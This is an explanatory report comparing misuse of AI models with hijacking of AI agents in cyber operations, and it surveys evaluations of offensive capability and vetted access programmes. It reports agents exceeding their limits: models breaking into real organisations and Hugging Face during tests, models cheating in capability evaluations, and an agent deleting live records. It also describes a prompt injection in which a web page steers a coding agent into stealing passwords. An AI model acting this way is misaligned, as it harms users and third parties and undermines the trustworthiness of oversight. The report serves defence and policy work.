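# Misuse of AI models and compromise of AI agents: two threat models for AI-enabled cyber operations

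## What are the two threats, and how do they differ?

A cyber operation is an attempt to get into, spy on or disrupt someone else's computer systems. Criminals run these operations for money, and states run them for intelligence or sabotage. Since large language models became good at writing and running code, attackers have used AI in two ways. In misuse, an attacker directs a capable model to carry out or assist an attack. In agent compromise, an attacker takes control of an AI system that someone else has deployed and uses its access against its owner. Misconfiguration can also cause harm, without any attacker. An operator gives an AI system more access, weaker isolation or less clear limits than intended, and the system does harm during an ordinary task.

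Security specialists compare dangers like these by writing a threat model for each, which states who might cause harm, what access and ability they have, what they would target, and what the effect would be. Keeping these five parts separate helps because most defences work on only one or two of them. For example, closing a criminal's account removes their access but not their skill. Deleting an unneeded password from a server limits the effect of a break-in but does not discourage attackers.

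### Models, agents and safeguards

A language model on its own takes in text and gives back text. It can draft a fraudulent email or explain a flaw in a program, but a person then has to send the email or exploit the flaw. An agent is a model with tools, data and credentials that let it act over many steps. The software around the model gives it the user's task, performs the action named in the model's output, such as opening a file or running a command, and returns the result to the model as more text. This loop repeats until the task is done or something stops it. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of the research on agents that can carry out attacks, adds memory and an execution environment to these parts, because an agent that keeps its state between steps can pursue a task for a long time.

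Much of the trouble comes from two features of this design. First, an agent with a credential (a password, key or token that proves to a computer system that its holder may do something) can do whatever the credential allows, whether or not the user intended it. Second, the model receives the user's instructions as text, just as it receives the web pages, emails and files that the agent opens, and it has no fully dependable way to tell which parts of that text carry the user's authority.

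Most people use the strongest models as a hosted service, sending requests to a model that runs on its developer's computers. This lets the developer apply several safeguards against attackers. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests. Separate systems called classifiers check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful, so a request that the model doesn't refuse may still fail. The developer also checks who is using each account and looks for patterns across many conversations that no single request would reveal. It can close an account based on what it finds.

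The layers that check identity exist partly because the content of a request is a poor guide to its purpose. An investigator responding to a break-in and the attacker may submit the same malicious code, and Siddik notes that a filter may be unable to tell them apart. Some developers therefore run vetted access programmes, which loosen the safeguards for users whose identity and purpose they have checked. Unrestricted access goes further and means use of a model with its cyber safeguards removed or largely switched off. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run them on private hardware and alter them, so the original developer cannot monitor conversations or close a user's account.

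### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion usually starts with reconnaissance, in which the attacker learns which of the target's machines face the internet, what software they run, and who works there. The attacker then gets in, for example by tricking an employee (social engineering, such as phishing emails), logging in with a stolen password, or exploiting a software flaw. A flaw unknown to the software's maker is called a zero-day, and one that is public but not yet patched everywhere is called an n-day. According to figures from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents among large organisations began through four well-known routes: attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and attacks on remote services.

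Once inside, the attacker installs tools, gains further privileges and moves from machine to machine (lateral movement) until something valuable is within reach. The next stage is exfiltration, or copying data out of the network. The last stage is the effect, such as a ransom demand, a leak or a stopped production line. Researchers use a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks, to measure how much of this chain a model can complete.

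AI may not help attackers equally at every stage. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, the NCSC estimated how much AI would help three classes of attacker up to 2025. It expected the largest gain in social engineering by less-skilled criminals and activists, who started from a low base. For lateral movement, it expected no gain for that group and minimal gain for everyone else, including the most capable states. This pattern makes sense for models that mostly wrote text, since fluent writing helps with a phishing email but does little for an attacker moving through an unfamiliar network. It is a poor guide to what agents can do now. The NCSC's view has since changed, judging by the title of a later post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

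### The three cases side by side

| | Misuse | Agent compromise | Misconfiguration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A person or group that directs a model to carry out or assist an attack | An outsider who gains control over what someone else's agent does | No attacker; an operator's mistake combines with the agent's actions |
| Access | An account with a hosted model, access through a reseller, or an open-weight model | A way to reach the agent, often through a web page, email, document or piece of software that it will read or use | Whatever the operator left open: a credential, a network connection, a missing limit |
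| Ability | The attacker's own skill plus what the model adds | Some knowledge of what the agent reads and can do; the agent's tools supply the rest | The agent's capacity to keep working at a task over many steps |
| Target | Any organisation the attacker picks | The agent's user or owner, and the systems the agent can reach | The operator's own systems, or a stranger's if the agent can reach them |
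| Effect | Theft, extortion, spying or disruption, possibly faster and against more victims | Theft or damage carried out with the user's permissions | Lost data, exposed secrets or an unintended intrusion |

The access row matters most for anyone choosing a defence. AI developers can't manage all misuse through their accounts, because many attackers never open one. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, a Brazilian news report on an NCSC warning, describes attackers who, since September 2026, have combined agent software built for authorised security testing with cheap open models or model access from illegal resellers. They exploited old flaws, but their attempts were faster and more persistent than before, at low cost.

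An attacker can compromise an agent without dealing with an AI developer. Compromising the agent can also shorten the intrusion, because an attacker who controls a company's agent may start inside the company's outer defences with a working credential. How far the attacker gets from there depends on what the company allowed the agent to access.

Agent compromise can also lead to misuse. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal article on the European Union's AI Act, raises the possibility that attackers hijack agents inside an AI company to steal its models. Whoever then ran a stolen model could bypass the company's safeguards and misuse the model.

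### Jailbreak and prompt injection

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections because both use text to make a model do something it should not. A jailbreak is input that a model's own user gives it to get it to do what its safeguards forbid. The user is the attacker, and the victim is usually somebody outside the conversation. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, which the agent follows as if its user had given them. Here the user is the victim. Siddik writes that untrusted content can redirect an agent without changing the user's task, so a user who rereads his own request will find nothing wrong with it.

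The term "prompt injection" does not have a settled meaning. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, lists both "direct" and "indirect" prompt injection. In the direct kind, a person types the manipulative instructions into the model, which overlaps heavily with jailbreaking. The definition above covers only the indirect kind, in which the instructions arrive through a document, web page or message.

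Jailbreaks and injected instructions call for different filters. A jailbreak seeks forbidden help, such as working attack code, and a classifier can look for that help in the model's answer. An injected instruction may request a routine agent task, such as sending a file to an address, which is harmful only because the user did not want that file sent there. A classifier that screens for attack code would not flag it, so a model could refuse every request for malicious software and still send its user's passwords to a stranger.

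### One coding agent, three situations

A coding agent of the kind software firms rent from AI developers can read and change a project's files, run commands and open web pages.

Suppose a criminal opens an account and directs the agent at a hospital's network. The agent has no right to be there, so it has to use stolen access, perhaps a nurse's password. If the AI developer's monitoring detects the exchange on its servers, the developer can block the requests or close the account. The hospital sees strange traffic at best, and can patch its software, lock accounts and disconnect machines. If the criminal switches to an open-weight model, the developer can't see or stop the attack, and the hospital has to defend itself without the developer's help. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a real case involving a hosted model, in which a group, most likely sponsored by the Chinese state, reportedly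 used agents built on Anthropic's Claude for espionage.

Now suppose a programmer at an ordinary firm asks the same agent to update a program according to the instructions on a supplier's web page. Someone has planted a few lines on the page that direct the agent to gather the passwords in the project and send them away. The agent does this with the programmer's authority. The firm's systems register what looks like normal use of an employee's tool, and the AI developer sees what looks like a routine job from a paying customer. The programmer could catch the theft by reading every step, but he uses the agent to avoid that work. The firm can best limit the loss, because it decides which passwords the agent can reach and where it can send data. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a similar case, which the security company PromptArmor published in November 2025, in which hidden instructions on a website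 led Google's Antigravity agent to collect a user's credentials and code and send them out.

In the last situation there is no attacker. The programmer asks the agent to clear out old test records, and a colleague has left a key to the live customer database in the project folder. The agent finds the key, uses it and deletes customers' records along with the test data. This time the agent's authority is genuine but broader than anyone meant to grant. No intruder alarm goes off because nobody has broken in, and an outsider could hardly tell the deletion from a legitimate one. Only the firm knows what the agent should have been able to open, and only the firm can withdraw the key.

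A misconfigured agent can harm organisations other than the one that deployed it. Siddik summarises three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, in which models on a security exercise reached the public internet and got into real organisations' systems. The instructions presented the exercise as an offline simulation, but the environment, which a third party ran, had a live connection. For the affected organisations, this was an intrusion regardless of what anyone had intended. Commenting on incidents of this kind, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called for real-time oversight and warned that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

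Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the companies that provide the underlying models have far more leverage over misuse than the organisations that deploy agents, because providers decide when to release a capability, who gets it and which security measures come with it. This is convincing for the criminal with an account, but less so for the hijacked agent, where the size of the loss depends on permissions that the deploying firm chose. When discussing how reliably agents perform, they write that deployers have "perhaps the greatest ability to control AI agents in deployment", and this applies at least as well to the hijacked coding agent.

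### How the two came to be assessed together

For some years specialists studied these threats separately. The NCSC's 2024 assessment covered attackers who use AI and explicitly excluded the threat to AI tools and the risks of building them into other systems. Academic work was similarly split but focused more on attacks against AI. Siddik compares his review with five earlier surveys and finds that three cover only attacks against agents or AI systems, while two also cover what capable agents can do to others.

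The NCSC's 2025 assessment covered both threats, though it gave most of its space to attackers' use of AI, including criminals who would bypass models' safeguards and sell the result as a service. It also judged that the spread of AI through British technology, especially critical infrastructure, "almost certainly" enlarges the attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker can try to get in. It named prompt injection, software flaws and attacks through suppliers as techniques that could already let an attacker use an AI system to reach the wider systems around it. It also warned about poor configuration and careless storage of credentials, problems similar to that of the misconfigured coding agent. The agency has since published a successor that looks ahead to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*.

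Some legal scholars put both threats under one name. Gardhouse and colleagues define misuse to include malicious actors who deploy their own agents and those who hijack other people's. This has some appeal for a legislator, since both threats involve a wrongdoer and an AI agent, and in either case the AI Act places its most demanding duties against misuse on the providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A security team, however, needs to distinguish the two threats to decide how to respond. A firm can do little about a stranger's use of a model on the stranger's own computer except strengthen its general defences, but it can immediately change what its own agent reads, holds and is able to do.

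## What can a frontier model do in an attack when its safeguards are off?

How strong a firm's general defences need to be depends partly on what a model can do for an attacker without safeguards. Testers measure this using versions of a model whose safeguards they or the developer have disabled or loosened, since otherwise they would mostly measure how often it refuses. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, ran its latest network tests on OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI's own scores for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, come from a less permissive setting. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), they reflect access through Daybreak Blue, a vetted access programme for defenders, and not the default version.

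The default version does much less for an attacker. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI limited Astra at launch to defensive tasks such as secure code review and blocked it from creating exploits. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests with the safeguards off measure what an attacker could do after getting past them, but not how hard it is to get past them.

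### Single tasks

The simplest test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system and the model tries to retrieve it. AISI has a suite of 95 such tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve*. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI staff explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it network access, though their post does not specify which safeguards were active. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well soon afterwards. Digital Today reports that it solved a reverse-engineering task (working out what a finished program does without its source code) in just over ten minutes, while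 AISI thought a human expert could need about 12 hours.

AISI also converts these results into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes an expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses 80% reliability and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had shortened to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

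It is hard to say by how much they beat them, because the tasks have become too easy. Only six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted the token cap. Without the cap, AISI can't calculate a horizon. The tasks are also self-contained, so they test a model's skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses but not its ability to find its way through an organisation's network.

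### Writing exploits

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and exploit benchmarks test whether a model can write one that works. Success usually means code execution, in which the attacked program runs commands the attacker chooses. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which starts from known flaws.

OpenAI had doubts about that score because a model may have seen older flaws and their exploits during training. It therefore built an internal version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. All were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra achieved code execution at a much higher rate than Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two zero-days, which OpenAI said it was reporting to the software's maintainers.

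The security vendor NeuralTrust reports that Astra scored 39% and Sol 11.5% on flaws too recent for either model to have memorised, apparently on this same internal test. If these figures are right, Astra's perfect score on the public benchmark is a poor guide to how it handles recent flaws. Some of the drop may be because the recent flaws are harder to exploit. Astra's lead over Sol remains large on these flaws, and memorisation can't easily explain it. On a different benchmark, ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central. The ExploitBench figures are OpenAI's own, and outsiders can't repeat the company's internal test.

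### Crossing a whole network

An exploit may get an attacker into one machine. Cyber ranges test the next stage, lateral movement from there to other machines, where the NCSC in 2024 expected AI to give little help. AISI describes its early ranges as simulated networks with a chain of weaknesses that starts after the attacker has gained access. A model succeeds if it reaches the end of the chain, and AISI also counts the steps it completes.

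The first of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range built around the computers that control industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

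With only ten attempts per checkpoint, the success rates on The Last Ones are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. These results alone don't establish that the newer checkpoint was better, but it probably was, because it also finished Cooling Tower, which the older one had failed to do. The older checkpoint's failure there is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

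Neither range had anyone defending it. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, and set out to build a harder range. This range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the security design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the fullest description. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own system for managing accounts and permissions. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each machine that looks for malicious activity.

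Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted route to the goal. The models started on a machine with network access but no login credentials. They had to gain administrative control of the research section and prove it by recovering a reusable form of the administrator's password. AISI gave them this objective but no hints.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed; an unrelated infrastructure problem cut the twelfth short. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of the model, succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security, the median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The five hours in many headlines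 refers to this run. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

How the models succeeded impressed AISI as much as the count. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. Here the models had to find a route that nobody had confirmed existed, whereas a planted chain of weaknesses rewards a model for recognising types it may know from training.

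An error in the range's network set-up also let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine, without first breaking into the company's outward-facing systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise". The models still had to get from there to the research administrator's account without being given credentials, so their success in the later part of the attack is still valid, but their ability to break in from outside remains untested. The error probably doesn't explain the gap between the Astra models and Sol, which failed every time and presumably had the same head start.

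All 23 successes took place on one network, so any accidental gap in that network was present in every run. The repetitions show that the Astra models can solve Zero Energy reliably, but they are much weaker evidence of how the models would perform on a network with different mistakes in it.

The published comparison on Zero Energy covers only OpenAI models, so it can't confirm the claim in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the Astra models are far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. AISI was still planning to test other companies' models. Mythos Preview solved an easier range in April, but no one has reported how it does on Zero Energy.

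### Real software and longer operations

A simulated network contains only what its builders put there, so some testers use real products instead. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to run three sets of tests on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* does not specify which safeguards were active.

The first set, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge gives the model a concrete security objective, and testers can verify whether the model met it. The targets contain no planted flaws, and the model may have to discover a zero-day or exploit a known flaw in a realistic configuration.

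CyScenarioBench, the second set, tests whether a model can carry out a long operation from beginning to end. The model has to plan, adapt as it learns more, and recover when a step fails. An agent that is good at each step can still do badly, for instance by continuing with a plan that has already failed. The third set, the Atomic Challenges, contains 22 small, well-defined tasks in three fields.

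| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | None | None |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
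| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

Sol was already strong at most of the small tasks, so the Atomic results explain little of the improvement elsewhere. Astra improved more on CyScenarioBench, where it succeeded at least once in 9 of 10 scenarios. This fits the results from AISI's ranges, where newer models outperform older ones when they have to sustain a long attack.

The FrontierCyber grades are Irregular's predictions of difficulty, and they don't match the models' results very well. Sol did about equally badly on all three lower grades, and Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones. The Elite grade is the exception, since neither model solved any of its challenges. Irregular also points out that most Medium and Hard challenges remained unsolved.

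Irregular concludes that offensive use of Astra could endanger real systems, but that what it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Astra found a zero-day in a widely deployed open-source database and wrote an exploit that could let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. On an up-to-date mobile device, it found a way for an app with permission only to read text messages to alter or delete them. It also exploited a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. Under ordinary settings, an attacker would need a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

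### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

That finding fits poorly with OpenAI's own rating. The company's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels that determine which precautions the company must take. *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models*, a summary by the aggregator Particle News, paraphrases the High level in cybersecurity as ability that could enable working zero-day exploits or assist stealthy intrusions into companies.

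A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems in actual use and write working exploits for them. The second is that it can devise and carry out new strategies for a complete attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. On this account, a model at the Critical level could do a skilled person's part itself, whereas one at the High level may still be a strong assistant to that person.

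On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had placed earlier models, including Sol, at High. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold, based on the exploit benchmarks and expert-led assessments. In those assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

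These are OpenAI's own results. They go further than Irregular's browser test because the sandbox was on this time, but they are still rather thin public evidence for the first condition, which requires "many" systems and no human intervention. OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system, names neither, and does not explain how much the experts steered the model. Some of the missing detail is understandable, since a full account of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also qualifies the claim, saying that Astra has this ability "with the right tools and access".

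Zero Energy is better evidence for the second condition, and it comes from outside the company. The models had only a goal, and they devised their own strategy against a hardened network. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report, says that the behaviour AISI observed supports OpenAI's Critical rating of both Astra models. That seems right, though a complete attack would include getting into the network from outside.

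The disagreement with Irregular comes largely from different uses of the word "hardened". Irregular reserves "fully hardened" for something that Astra did not break, while AISI uses "hardened" for a network with strong settings and no staff watching it. A system can be hardened in AISI's sense without being fully hardened in Irregular's. OpenAI's caution is reasonable either way, because waiting for Astra to succeed against the best-protected targets would have meant releasing it with weaker safeguards in the meantime.

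### From the range to a real network

A real intruder has to worry about getting caught. In AISI's earlier ranges, a model faced no consequences for setting off an alarm, so avoiding detection gave it no advantage. Zero Energy added automated protection on individual machines, but it still had no security team to investigate alerts, disconnect machines or change passwords. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took more than 15 hours, which would give an attentive security team time to act but would protect a firm much less if nobody monitored its systems at night.

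The published evidence of progress is also weakest for stealth. Astra did better than Sol on almost everything Irregular measured, but both succeeded at evasion in about half of attempts. These results come from a small set of tasks and a single tester, so they can't establish how a model would fare against a competent security team. Similarly, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the Zero Energy results provide no evidence that a model "could evade a capable security operations team", according to Infosecurity Magazine.

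The models began inside the network in AISI's ranges, though in Zero Energy this was an accident. An outside attacker would first have to break in. That takes work, but criminals already do it routinely, so an attacker could break in with existing methods and leave the rest to the model. AISI plans to test two starting positions in its next version of Zero Energy, one inside the network and one outside, which should make it possible to measure the ability to break in separately from the ability to operate once inside.

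Help Net Security, citing AISI's technical report, lists several other features of Zero Energy that made the task easier. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login secrets, because they did not work well inside the simulation. That could matter because the goal of the test was to recover a login secret. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and the network was small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations now use to manage identities.

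Some of the differences made the simulated network harder to attack. Unlike a real company, Zero Energy had no employees who could fall for a trick and no old machines that nobody had updated. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

Paying for a model's work would no longer be the main obstacle to an attack. At the median price for GPT-6.2 Astra, a thousand successful runs would cost $168,000, which a well-funded criminal group or a state could afford. The full attack would cost more, because the attacker would also have to pay for initial access, failed attempts and a way to hide their tracks. Nobody can simply buy the version of Astra that AISI tested, either.

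AISI argues that its results are more likely to understate the models' ability than to overstate it. In The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the institute calls them "a floor, not a ceiling". Better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could all improve performance, and AISI did not measure how much the models would add to a human attacker's work. In other research, AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable an agent appears. However, AISI reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score doesn't always mean that a model solved the intended problem.

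The floor applies only to what the models can do on a network like Zero Energy. It doesn't set a minimum success rate against real companies, where defenders could stop attacks that the range allowed to continue. According to Mathur, AISI acknowledges that a real attacker would have to deal with the model's safeguards and monitoring, obtain initial access, and avoid or outpace any security team on watch.

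The speed of the change worries AISI most. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had finished The Last Ones. Astra, released five months later, finished a much harder range in every completed run, and AISI sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow. This speed is a stronger reason for concern than any single score. The flaws in Zero Energy make it difficult to say exactly how capable the Astra models are, but they do not hide the difference between Sol's failure and Astra's success.

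The NCSC's judgement is similarly qualified. Haigh warns against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thinks the newest models might be able to compromise some British companies' networks without human help, and calls this "perhaps likely" given the security practices the agency commonly sees. He advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to fix flaws within hours rather than days. Help Net Security reports that he also expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027.

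## Who has access to capable models without the usual limits?

Haigh expects open-weight models to catch up with Astra during 2027. If they do, anyone with enough computing power will be able to run a model of that strength without safeguards. For now, far fewer people have such access. They include developers' own staff, outside testers, some government bodies, organisations that have passed a developer's checks, and thieves using somebody else's account. Everyone else who wants a model without limits has to use a weaker one with open weights.

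The safeguards differ between these groups. A developer can loosen its classifiers for some kinds of work and keep them for others, or it can remove every cyber safeguard and rely on the user's precautions. Ordinary customers get all the safeguards. At OpenAI, separate monitoring systems block large-scale automated searches for flaws and the building of exploits that chain several flaws together, in addition to the model's own refusals.

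### Developers, evaluators and governments

A developer's employees use a model before anyone outside does. In the browser and operating-system tests behind Astra's Critical rating, the model had up to 64 subordinate agents. OpenAI says its experts supervised for safety and checked the results but gave the model no ideas.

OpenAI tightened its internal rules after July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later. OpenAI now encrypts saved versions of Astra and restricts who can open them. A monitoring system covers all work in which an Astra model uses tools and alerts staff who can stop the work. Employees can use a new Astra model as a coding agent only after it passes tests of whether it stays within its limits, and OpenAI restricts that use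 at first.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar changes. The company says it cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights (a model's parameters) or customer data. Its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. At the end of August, it was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than intended. Both companies are describing controls over their own staff that outsiders have little way to check.

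Anthropic also supplies models with reduced safeguards to outside cyber evaluators and some early partners. The partners who have Claude Mythos 5, a later model in the same line as Mythos Preview, use it without cyber safeguards. In the summer of 2026, models without these safeguards took unauthorised actions on real systems during external tests. Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Evaluators should run tests in a sealed environment, by default with no internet connection, and check that it is sealed before each evaluation. They should also tell the model which targets and actions are off limits, and run a live monitor that ends the test if the model breaches those limits.

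Anthropic depends on the evaluators to follow these practices because the tests run on the evaluators' computers. As of 31 August, Anthropic had not finished similar rules for the partners who use Mythos 5.

Some outside testers work with the safeguards switched on. When four private organisations tried to jailbreak Astra for OpenAI, the company told them which layer of its safeguards had blocked each attempt. This gave them more information than an ordinary customer would have.

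Governments test models through bodies such as AISI, and they can also be customers. OpenAI has a separate application route for them. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which describes the company's vetted access, a government team that stages attacks to test its own side's defences can also apply. The team must name its leader, give its approximate size, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide evidence of skill, such as professional certificates.

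Anthropic wrote in an earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program* that it takes a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or repurpose them. Neither company's programme page names a government agency that has access, so the public knows less about government use than about use by companies. Anthropic did disclose in *Project Glasswing* (2026), the April announcement of its first programme for defenders, that it was discussing Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

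### Anthropic's three tiers

Project Glasswing initially gave a small group access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The group comprised launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Security professionals outside this group could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the safeguards on less capable Claude models. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged the two programmes into one with three access tiers. Every tier includes the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but users in higher tiers face fewer blocks.

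| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences, and exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
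| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | No set target |

Applicants for Defense Access prove their identity, describe their security work and accept the programme's terms. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access requires evidence of professional work. An established testing firm can qualify with one strong piece of evidence, such as a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a document from a recent job. These requirements would stop a casual impostor, but a patient criminal group or a state's front company might be able to meet them.

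Anthropic also sets security conditions, because an approved user's account is valuable to a thief. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication and access keys that expire within seven days. The upper tiers add background checks, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic's software enforces some of these conditions, such as the limit on keys, but for others Anthropic relies on the organisation's statement that it meets them.

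In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious purpose. Users may work only on their own organisation's systems or on bug bounty research, in which companies invite outsiders to look for flaws. Security firms need separate approval to use their access for clients.

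Anthropic keeps participants' data to look for misuse, and by default it requires human review of automated warnings. However, organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for its Mythos models or for Claude Fable, another of its most capable models, can use the programme for internal work with no retention. Anthropic has fewer records to investigate if something goes wrong with these users, so the initial vetting matters more.

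The US government takes part in the in-depth review of each organisation that applies for Specialized Access, the tier with the loosest safeguards. Anthropic doesn't name the agency involved or explain who decides if the agency and the company disagree. Anthropic intends to admit organisations outside the United States, so a foreign power grid operator could need a review involving the US government to get into this tier. Most infrastructure operators, however, can do their work with Defense Access. Existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without new approval for the models they already used.

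### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI started a similar programme in February, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). It used automated identity checks for individuals and gave a limited set of organisations more permissive models. OpenAI later added higher tiers with access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with extra training for security work. In August it introduced the present two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and a newer specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been experiencing high refusal rates from the leading models.

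Access narrowed temporarily with Astra's release in September. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI would at first restrict the model's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. According to Fortune, OpenAI declined to name the first organisations with access.

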